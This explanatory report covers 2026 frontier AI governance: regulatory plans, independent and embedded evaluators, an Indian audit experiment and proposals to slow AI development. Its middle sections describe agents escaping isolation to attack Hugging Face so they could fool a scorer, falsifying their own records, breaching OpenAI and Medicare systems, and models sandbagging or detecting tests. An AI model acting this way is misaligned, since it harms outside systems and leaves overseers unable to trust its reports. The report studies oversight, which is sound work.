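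Meta's plan has no role for the evaluator. The board would compare the model with criteria it had already approved, and officials who had examined a checkpoint could only advise. Zuckerberg also asks for stronger evidence than an evaluator could usually supply. He wrote that criminals have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have seldom done so, and that Meta should change its strategy if "harmful examples emerge". An evaluator's forecast of what an amateur could do does not meet that condition, and it would no longer be needed once harm had occurred.

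The regulator Microsoft proposes could settle the matter before launch by refusing a licence. Pielemeier and colleagues do not explain in their summary how that regulator would choose between two expert opinions.

Of the 2026 plans, only Anthropic's gives an outside evaluator's finding a legal effect of its own. This would make the evaluator powerful and give the developer a strong reason to look for a lenient one. Some of the pressure Karnofsky felt under Anthropic's old policy would pass to the evaluator, so its independence and pay would matter even more.

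No plan specifies how much biological risk is too much. Anthropic's plan uses the phrase "significant risk" and leaves the evaluator to decide what qualifies, Hassabis leaves the decision to the standards body, and Meta and OpenAI leave it to the developer. The decision is partly about how much danger the public should accept for useful medical research, but none of the plans gives the public a direct say in it.

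### Rules written by the biggest companies

On 13 September Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI developer Cohere, accused the leading labs of trying to form "a cartel by any other name". Cohere sells AI systems to banks, telecommunications companies and defence ministries. Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails and that the cost of cyberattacks is falling faster than defences are improving. He objects to a few dominant Silicon Valley companies setting the world's rules for AI and deciding how fast it advances, while asking for relief from competition law.

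He offers two precedents. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, recognised three credit-rating firms without publishing criteria for others to qualify. There were still only three 25 years later. Companies paid the rating firms to grade their bonds, and the firms later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. In 1985 European carmakers lobbied for an exemption from competition rules, arguing that cars were so complex and safety-critical that manufacturers had to control who sold and repaired them.

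The credit-rating case is a good warning about private evaluators, especially under a plan in which an official body chooses a few assessors, keeps its criteria vague and lets developers pay them. Anthropic's framework includes safeguards against these problems, namely published standards for evaluators, pooled funding and, in high-stakes cases, random assignment. OpenAI's certification scheme would also need open criteria and a way for new assessors to qualify.

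Gomez's cartel charge fits a FARO better than it fits Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans. A cartel's members control its rules, but under those two plans a public agency or Congress would have the final say. Only companies with frontier models would belong to a FARO, so a smaller rival could have no say in writing the standards but would have to obey them once it reached the frontier. Hassabis's independent majority and seats for open-source representatives would lessen this problem. Gomez competes with the companies he accuses, so both he and they have a commercial interest.

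Regulatory capture might give large companies rules so costly that smaller ones can't compete, or rules so weak that they change nothing. Axios raised the first concern about start-ups and open-source developers, which lack the lawyers, security teams and government contacts of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. If compliance cost $20 million a year, for example, it would take 4% of the revenue of a developer earning $500 million but only 0.04% from one earning $50 billion. Revenue thresholds protect the smallest companies, but a company just above a threshold would still spend a larger share of its revenue on compliance than the largest developers would.

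The second kind seems more likely here. The plans mostly exempt small developers, but several let large ones write their own standards or ignore a bad test result. California's legislators had already weakened SB 53 after industry lobbying. Gondwe (2026) raised a related objection in the title *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*. Google would confine the FARO to frontier risks and leave most harms from everyday AI to existing law, so the company's own plan would determine which harms get a dedicated regulator.

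Google replies that America already uses private bodies of this kind, including FINRA and the organisation that sets reliability standards for the electricity grid, both under federal supervision. Some of its examples are poor, since doctors don't have to join the American Medical Association to practise. FINRA is a better comparison, but it has more than 3,000 member firms, and stockbrokers who deal with the public generally can't operate without joining. If five AI developers paid equally for a FARO, each would provide a fifth of its budget. Unless the law made membership and fees compulsory, the body would have trouble disciplining any of them.

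In June, AI executives asked G7 leaders to share oversight with companies through a common standards process. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) suggests accepting the offer on condition that governments and civil society take part and the results are enforceable. This compromise would keep the companies' expertise and address the main part of Gomez's complaint, which is about who gets to participate.

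### What happens to open-weight models

Open-weight models are a problem for any plan that relies on correcting mistakes after release. An agency can order a company to switch off a model running on its own servers, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have already copied. Anthropic's proposed power to restrict deployed models would therefore do little against a dangerous open-weight model, and protection would depend mostly on a check before release.

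Zuckerberg fears that such checks would concentrate AI in a few companies and governments. He told Axios that centralisation worried him more than any specific risk others were discussing (*Zuckerberg*, 2026). He compares AI to a brilliant lawyer, who gives an unfair advantage in court if only one person has one but improves justice if everyone does. He argues that universal access to strong cybersecurity tools would likewise make systems safer, and points out that companies used open models to patch flaws when dealing with incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in.

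The argument is plausible for software, where a defender with the same tool can find and repair a flaw, sometimes within hours. It is much weaker for biology, because a pathogen can spread before anyone has a vaccine, and knowing how to make one doesn't make people immune. Zuckerberg would respond by controlling the physical materials and speeding up the approval of new treatments. Anthropic wants similar measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, but alongside model testing.

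Hassabis would apply his tests to open and closed models from any country. He told Axios that within 18 months dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities could exist in open models beyond any government's control. But a ban from the American market would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing its weights or an American from downloading them. It could at most keep the model off American cloud services and out of large companies. Anthropic's financial test leaves another gap by exempting any developer with little AI revenue and under $1 billion in research spending, however dangerous its model.

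### Political control and the accounting model

The United States may no longer be able to create an independent federal regulator for AI, which people who distrust the companies might prefer. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, writes that since the Supreme Court decided Trump v. Slaughter in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. Gadinis was responding to a post in which Trump wrote that AI's only necessary guardrail was a strong and smart president. An AI regulator modeled on FINRA would have the same problem if it reported, as the Treasury wanted, to a Treasury official whom the president could fire.

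Anthropic's court option and its fixed list of violations would make it harder for an administration to punish a developer it disliked, but would do much less to prevent favouritism. A president could protect a friendly developer by telling the agency not to sue, and no one else could bring the case under the framework. OpenAI's plan limits the damage by giving CAISI no power to block, but officials could still delay an evaluation until the deadline passed.

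Gadinis proposes that an independent board write the standards and independent auditors check compliance. He notes that companies have substantial internal systems. Microsoft's review of sensitive uses, for example, has covered more than 1,900 cases since 2019 and once led the company to refuse to put live facial recognition on police body cameras. But he argues that these companies lack an outsider to confirm that the process took place and a written standard to check it against.

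Gadinis takes accounting as his model. Professional bodies founded the International Accounting Standards Committee in London in 1973, and he says it was "a club" for a quarter of a century. The US Securities and Exchange Commission then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 reformers separated its board from the industry that funded it. Members worked full-time, gave up their positions with firms and took salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 securities regulators gained a veto over appointments to the board, but not over its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require those standards, and the United States has a similar board of its own.

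An AI board built this way could be funded by companies without giving them seats, which would solve a problem that the FARO leaves open. It would also be harder for a president to control than an agency. Its standards could spread to other countries without a treaty, as accounting standards have.

But the accounting board became independent because the SEC could withhold something the board wanted, so the history doesn't show that an industry reforms itself without the state. Frontier developers would need similar pressure, perhaps from a law that required compliance or from governments that refused to buy from companies that failed an audit. Someone would also have to act when a developer failed an audit and launched anyway. In the biological case, the board could set a risk limit in advance and an auditor could report that the model exceeded it, but only a public authority could compel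 the developer to stop.

Such a board can also give in to political pressure, as the American accounting board did in 2009 when Congress pressed it to relax its rules on valuing bank assets. Time is a greater difficulty. The international board took 28 years to become independent, even though accounting was already centuries old. Tests for dangerous AI capabilities can become obsolete in months, and a board that waited for settled methods would have few standards to issue. A new board could instead begin with rules on evidence, such as how much time and access an evaluator needs and what a risk report must disclose.

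### A network instead of a single authority

Konstantinos Komaitis, an internet policy specialist, would govern AI the way the internet is governed, through a distributed network rather than a central authority. Engineers write the internet's technical standards in open groups such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, a separate organisation coordinates domain names, and regional registries hand out addresses. Companies, universities, governments and campaigners can take part in much of this work, and a government that captures one institution doesn't gain control of the rest.

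For AI, such a network would directly address Gomez's complaint about participation and Gadinis's about presidents. It could work well for tasks where everyone gains from a common approach, such as standardizing incident report formats or methods for testing models. Several bodies could also try different tests at once, which is useful when nobody knows which are best.

It is less suited to stopping a dangerous release. Networks adopt internet standards because they otherwise couldn't exchange data with each other. A developer that ignores a safety standard still has a model that works just as well, and it may reach the market sooner.

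The internet has some examples of enforcement without a central authority. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to confirm a website's identity. Browser makers stopped trusting its certificates, and it was bankrupt within weeks. Cloud providers, app stores and insurers could similarly refuse to host, list or insure an AI model that had failed a recognised test. But only a few companies make the main browsers, and the largest cloud providers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all develop or invest in frontier models.

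## Autumn 2026: independent evaluators, their access and their pay

Most plans for overseeing frontier AI depend on outsiders who can judge a model without relying on its developer's claims. By autumn 2026, a handful of organisations were doing this work. The EU's AI Office could demand access by law, but the others could see only what a developer agreed to show them.

### Who the evaluators are

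METR, the nonprofit that proposed safety frameworks in 2023, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It relies on donations but, according to its *Why donate?*, can't accept any from employees of frontier developers. METR's *Updates* reports that donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Apollo Research specialises in models that deceive people or undermine the controls on them. It also markets a monitoring tool, so it could end up evaluating a developer that is also its customer.

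Taxpayers fund UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, so neither depends on developers' fees. But both answer to politicians and still need developers' consent, which Anthropic reportedly withheld from UK AISI in September.

Commercial firms are newer to this work. Anthropic has taken on the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, alongside SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. Illinois will create a market for yearly audits in 2028, and the companies that signed the accord in September promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Large consultancies know how to examine a big organisation, but their clients normally choose and pay them.

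### Testing, judging and auditing

Independent evaluation includes three different jobs, though people often call all of it auditing. An evaluator who tests a model measures what it can do or how it behaves, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release. An evaluator who judges a risk assessment reads the company's argument and evidence that its models are safe enough, and decides whether the conclusion follows. An auditor compares what the company did with a written rule.

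Suppose a model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, and its developer relies on filters to prevent this. Testing would reveal the ability. Someone reviewing the developer's risk assessment would have to judge whether the filters make the remaining danger small. An auditor might only confirm that the developer had tested the filters on the dates it promised, so the developer could pass the audit even if its risk assessment was badly wrong.

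In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Its recent work goes further, but METR still can't make a company do anything.

### An outside review, from access to publication

METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report that dealt with automated research, the danger that AI might speed up its own development faster than people can control it. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether the review's findings depended on it.

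On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It was useful to hear this from an outsider with no product launch at stake, because Holden Karnofsky had described pressure inside Anthropic, under its old policy, to find that models had not reached such thresholds.

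The same day, METR published a wider study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the study, Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives this reason some support. In the model, teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities, and rivals could learn a good deal about Anthropic's capabilities from figures on how fast its research is speeding up.

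METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to put it together. Another expert might have read it differently, but no other expert can see it to check METR's conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement where they previously had to trust Anthropic's, though this is an improvement because METR doesn't profit from Anthropic's models.

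In a pilot exercise in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

A review can also improve the company's own document. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February report. It wrote the second expecting that Anthropic would update its public report accordingly. But reviews are slow. The November one appeared nearly four months after the date of the models it covered, and Anthropic had released newer models by then.

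### The Hugging Face incident

METR's most important case began in July 2026, when OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents (copies of a model that work through long tasks on their own) to work on a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, whose systems they had not been asked to touch.

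No outside evaluator or regulator uncovered the Hugging Face incident before OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed it. On 28 July METR responded by proposing that companies log incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to independent investigators, who would try to establish why the agents acted as they did (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). The following evening OpenAI gave investigators access.

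#### What METR could see

Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. At first they worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. That sample could show what the attackers did, but not how many other agents saw the messages and did not join the attack. After the team complained of gaps, OpenAI handed over 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board, whether or not they took part. The investigators also had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

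The investigators could ask for more data than the access agreed at the start gave them, and OpenAI supplied it several times. By the end, they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) credits these broader datasets with greatly strengthening the result.

#### What METR concluded

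METR found that the agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. The investigators concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had originally reported that its agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks, which gave them a reason to look for ways to cheat. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into in the required way.

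The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and roughly 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified entries. METR saw no sign that any agent had erased evidence of its actions on a larger scale, but could not rule it out.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. An evaluator who tested only finished products would not have examined the research model.

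#### What METR could not settle

OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, which ended on 13 July. The investigation excluded the following days, when agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. It also excluded earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's internal inquiry and its plans for preventing a repeat. METR could therefore give the public an independent account of what the agents did in one week, but it did not assess whether OpenAI should have caught them sooner or had since fixed its controls, both of which a regulator would need to know.

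The volume of data caused another difficulty. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, or word fragments, so METR delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. METR didn't catch it lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. Investigators would normally avoid relying on a subject of the investigation to summarise the evidence, but METR could not have covered so much material in the time without AI.

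METR took no payment from OpenAI, only free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private report contained more than a hundred. METR judged that OpenAI had removed nothing else important, except where noted in the text.

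METR turned down OpenAI's money but still had to consider how its report would affect its chances of being invited back. To its credit, it acknowledged in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that during the investigation it was "consciously aware" that it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. This concern influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, although METR stands by its conclusions.

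OpenAI published its own account on the same day, 26 August. METR had not seen it in advance and did not check its claims. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) is partly about what OpenAI still hadn't disclosed.

### Relying on the company to tell

The Hugging Face break-in was one of many incidents. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one of its agents also breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister thought the direct effects were minor but called the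 incident "completely unacceptable".

When OpenAI discloses a breach months after it happened, outsiders usually can't tell whether the company kept quiet or took that long to notice. A law that punishes late reporting addresses only the first case, because a company can't report what its monitoring missed. Even that case is only partly covered today. California's reporting rule didn't apply to the Hugging Face break-in and probably wouldn't have applied to the Medicare breach either.

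OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the 19 cases, since few laws obliged it to. A company that reports its failures looks worse than one that stays silent or never looks for them. The Decoder noted that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major developers, so OpenAI's longer public list doesn't prove that its agents are the least reliable. Comparing companies fairly would require someone who could look for incidents the same way at each one.

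### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and study both its training process and its finished models. Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack as one of his reasons and asked governments to require the same of other frontier developers. Sam Altman promised that day that OpenAI would match the commitment.

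Later that month, Apollo Research made the technical case in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argued that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model may do harm inside the company before its release. Much also depends on company procedures that testing the model can't reveal, such as whether monitoring covers every place where a model runs. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

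#### The banking precedent

Both Amodei and Anthropic compared the idea to bank supervision. Regulators station examiners in the largest banks to review internal records and talk to staff throughout the year. This suits a business whose risks can change between annual inspections.

Comparing embedded evaluators to bank examiners overstates the evaluators' power. A bank examiner works for a public authority that can order the bank to fix serious problems, and the bank can't send the examiner home or choose a friendlier one. METR has none of these powers or protections at Anthropic. Even examiners with legal backing sometimes fail. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

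#### What the companies have put in place

Anthropic announced its first embedded team on 15 October. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

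These terms are tighter than those for the studies METR published in November, in which Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. Whether they make much difference in practice depends on how broadly Anthropic interprets a category such as model architecture. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to narrow the gap between what it knows about its systems and what evaluators know. It also ruled out evaluators who hold its shares.

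OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four groups, each with a defined task.

| Embedded team | What it studies | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people; no veto on publication |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
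| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; some become public |

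Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the programme fell short of Altman's promise. OpenAI gives each team the resources its assignment requires, such as training data, source code and unfinished models, whereas an employee can follow up a strange remark in a meeting without first showing that it falls within an agreed project. METR's experience in August suggests that this freedom matters, since its findings improved each time OpenAI let it look more widely.

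The publication rules are also stricter in one respect. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned over lunch that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo would have to find this in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it before publishing it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the findings, but it couldn't report what the engineer had said. A company has good reason to keep gossip out of a formal report, but this rule also gives OpenAI some control over the kind of information that justifies placing evaluators inside the company.

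Apollo also won the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes as essential. It has already used that right. On 4 December, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed the project and that Apollo might therefore be unable to reach a firm conclusion. If Apollo had not been free to say so, readers might have taken an inconclusive report as reassurance.

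Goodfire, by contrast, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers understand and debug their models, which Mowshowitz compared to contract work. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it should not count as independent scrutiny.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a task that is more useful to the public, because the pilot will investigate how good OpenAI's internal tests are. Most of what anyone knows about a model's behaviour comes from the developer's own tests. If those tests are bad at detecting deception, clean results in a system card are weak evidence that the model is honest.

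### The Gujarat experiment

Most independent evaluators of AI are still small nonprofits. If more laws require outside audits, commercial firms will probably do many of them, paid by the companies they audit. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually good evidence of what can go wrong under that arrangement and how to prevent it.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the plant's emissions and reports to the state regulator. On paper the system had strong safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

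But the plants chose and paid the auditors. Some audits cost as little as $200 to $300, often less than the cost of collecting the readings, which suggests that some auditors never took them. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put half of them under new rules for two years:

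- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency returned unannounced to 20% of the auditor's readings, chosen at random, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if these checks showed that they had been accurate.

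The other half kept the old system. To find out how honest its reports were, the researchers sent the same agencies to a random sample of those plants too, without using the results to reward or punish anyone.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract the least attention. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely, a drop of 23 percentage points. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants under the new rules, so the dishonesty came mostly from the old system and not from a few bad auditors.

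The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties once it had reliable reports.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They did find some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They also warned that the results might not apply to other industries.

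### What Gujarat suggests for AI

Anthropic expects developers to shop for the least demanding evaluator, and its June framework contains remedies that resemble parts of the Gujarat reform.

| In Gujarat | In AI today | In Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Developers choose whom to admit | Agencies could randomly assign highly rated evaluators, especially when the stakes are high |
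| A central fund pays | Donors fund METR; clients usually pay commercial firms | Government money or a common industry fund |
| An independent agency repeats 20% of the measurements | Nobody does this routinely | Agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning |
| Accurate auditors earn more | No equivalent | No equivalent |

The framework also suggests licensing evaluators and making them wait before taking a job with a developer. Gujarat had certification and a limit on how long an auditor could serve a client, but its auditors still lied. Lawmakers who can't adopt every measure should therefore prioritize rules on who chooses and pays the evaluator.

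The biggest omission is the repeat check, in which a second team repeats some of an evaluator's findings. These checks need not be very frequent. If the second team repeats one finding in five, an evaluator who slants a single finding has a 20% chance of having it checked, and one who slants ten findings over several reports has an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked. That is a strong deterrent for a firm that hopes to stay in the business.

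The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes auditing of AI developers, has proposed four assurance levels. They range from reviews with limited time and access to continuous verification that could withstand a company's attempts to deceive the auditor. METR's August investigation, with six days on site and data that OpenAI had collected, belongs towards the lower end. These levels would help readers judge how much weight to give a finding. But extensive access would not be enough if the developer also picked and paid the auditor. Gujarat's auditors could enter the factories and take whatever readings they needed, and nearly a third of their reports were still false.

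METR, by contrast, has protected itself well from the influence of developers' money but depends on developers for access. Random assignment would help with that too, provided the law required developers to admit whichever evaluator was assigned. An evaluator with guaranteed access would not have to worry, as METR did in August, that a developer might not invite it back after a harsh report.

### Where the comparison fails

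In Gujarat, a second team could check a reading by measuring the same chimney a few weeks later and expect roughly the same number. Nobody has a comparable way to measure how dangerous an AI model is. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities METR tracks were also getting harder to measure. METR and Anthropic looked at the same confidential evidence in the autumn, and both were unsure what it meant. If a second evaluator had disagreed with METR, that would not have shown that either was dishonest.

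It is hard to pay evaluators for accurate estimates of unlikely catastrophes. An evaluator might put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% when it is really 5%, and the catastrophe would probably not happen. If a regulator instead rewarded evaluators for agreeing with each other, it could encourage them to copy the most respected one.

The method should work better for narrower questions. A second team could rerun a test on the same version of a model, count the falsified entries in the same transcripts, or check whether monitoring was on during the dates a company claimed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed repeatable tests and expertise as well as access. Regulators could apply repeat checks to facts like these now, and ask evaluators to publish their reasoning when the answer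 depends on judgement.

Models can also interfere with their own evaluations. GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform on tests when instructed to, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to falsify their own records. An honest evaluator could therefore report a false result, and so could a team that repeated the test, regardless of who paid them.

Random assignment also needs a pool of competent evaluators, and few people in the world can do this work. Sending a group that specialises in AI deception to assess biological weapons would be pointless. Each new evaluator with deep access also gives thieves another target. METR disclosed two security incidents in August. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A larger pool would need money for security as well as salaries.

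Gujarat's factories cut their pollution because a regulator could punish them, or even close them, for what the auditors found. An American developer that receives a damning evaluation today faces bad publicity and perhaps an argument over whether it followed its own framework. Better rules on choosing and paying evaluators would make their reports more honest, but AI developers would still have less reason than the factories did to act on them.

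## September to December 2026: the call to slow down together

Dario Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators was the first part of a larger proposal. On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called on all frontier developers to improve their models more slowly. Two of his main rivals quickly agreed in public. By early December, however, the companies had no common limit, were arguing about how to measure one, and had released stronger models.

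### Amodei's argument

Two developments persuaded Amodei. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could move too fast for people to understand and control the results. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

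Amodei had seen little point in the 2023 calls for a pause, because studying the dangers of AI with the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can use them to learn how such behaviour arises and how to prevent it. He thought that spending an extra year or two on this work could greatly reduce the risk. By that reasoning, a delay is worth little if companies spend it on something else.

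His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. It didn't promise to slow down alone, which fits its decision in February to stop promising a unilateral pause. Starting with evaluators makes sense because a company can't rely on a rival's promise to slow down without a way to check it, but nobody has set a limit for the evaluators to check.

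### Support and objections

Sam Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and that pacing had been a major topic inside OpenAI in recent weeks. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Agreeing in principle committed them to little while the companies still had to work out the limits. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) warned that putting the idea into practice would be harder.

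Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the company winning the race set its pace. He believed Amodei was sincere, but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public. The company was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf thought every part of the plan benefited Anthropic and that the company would revise any part that got in its way. He cited Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who had said the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm.

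Karpf is right that one company shouldn't decide this for everyone, but whether a slowdown favours the leader depends on the type of limit. Suppose the leader is three months ahead. If every company has to work at half speed, the others need six months to reach the leader's present position, so its advantage lasts longer. If they all have to stop at the same level of capability, the others catch up and the advantage disappears.

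In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged "a real tension" in Anthropic's position. He thought that a leading company has more power to pull its rivals towards good practices, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He still considered a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

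In the same November essay, he outlined possible legislation with five elements. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set "speed limits" to keep AI from completely taking over its own improvement, and would control the pace of frontier development more generally. This meets part of Karpf's objection, since elected representatives would decide. But they would start from an outline written by the head of a leading developer, which includes the type of limit most likely to suit a company in the lead.

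Meta objects to the delay. Mark Zuckerberg warned in August that even a month's delay could lose the United States its lead, and that warning applies much more strongly to Amodei's year or two than to a 30-day government review.

### What antitrust law allows

An agreement between rivals to slow down also closely resembles the agreements that antitrust law exists to prevent. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal whatever the reason. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it. A company that slows down entirely on its own does not violate section 1, because it has made no agreement.

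If three developers agreed not to release a more capable model before July 2027, their customers would have to wait for a product that competition would have given them sooner. If a court classed the agreement as a restriction on output, good motives would not be a defense. Even under the rule of reason, the companies would have to show a benefit to competition, and preventing a catastrophe might not count. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, had warned in June that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic was then discussing.

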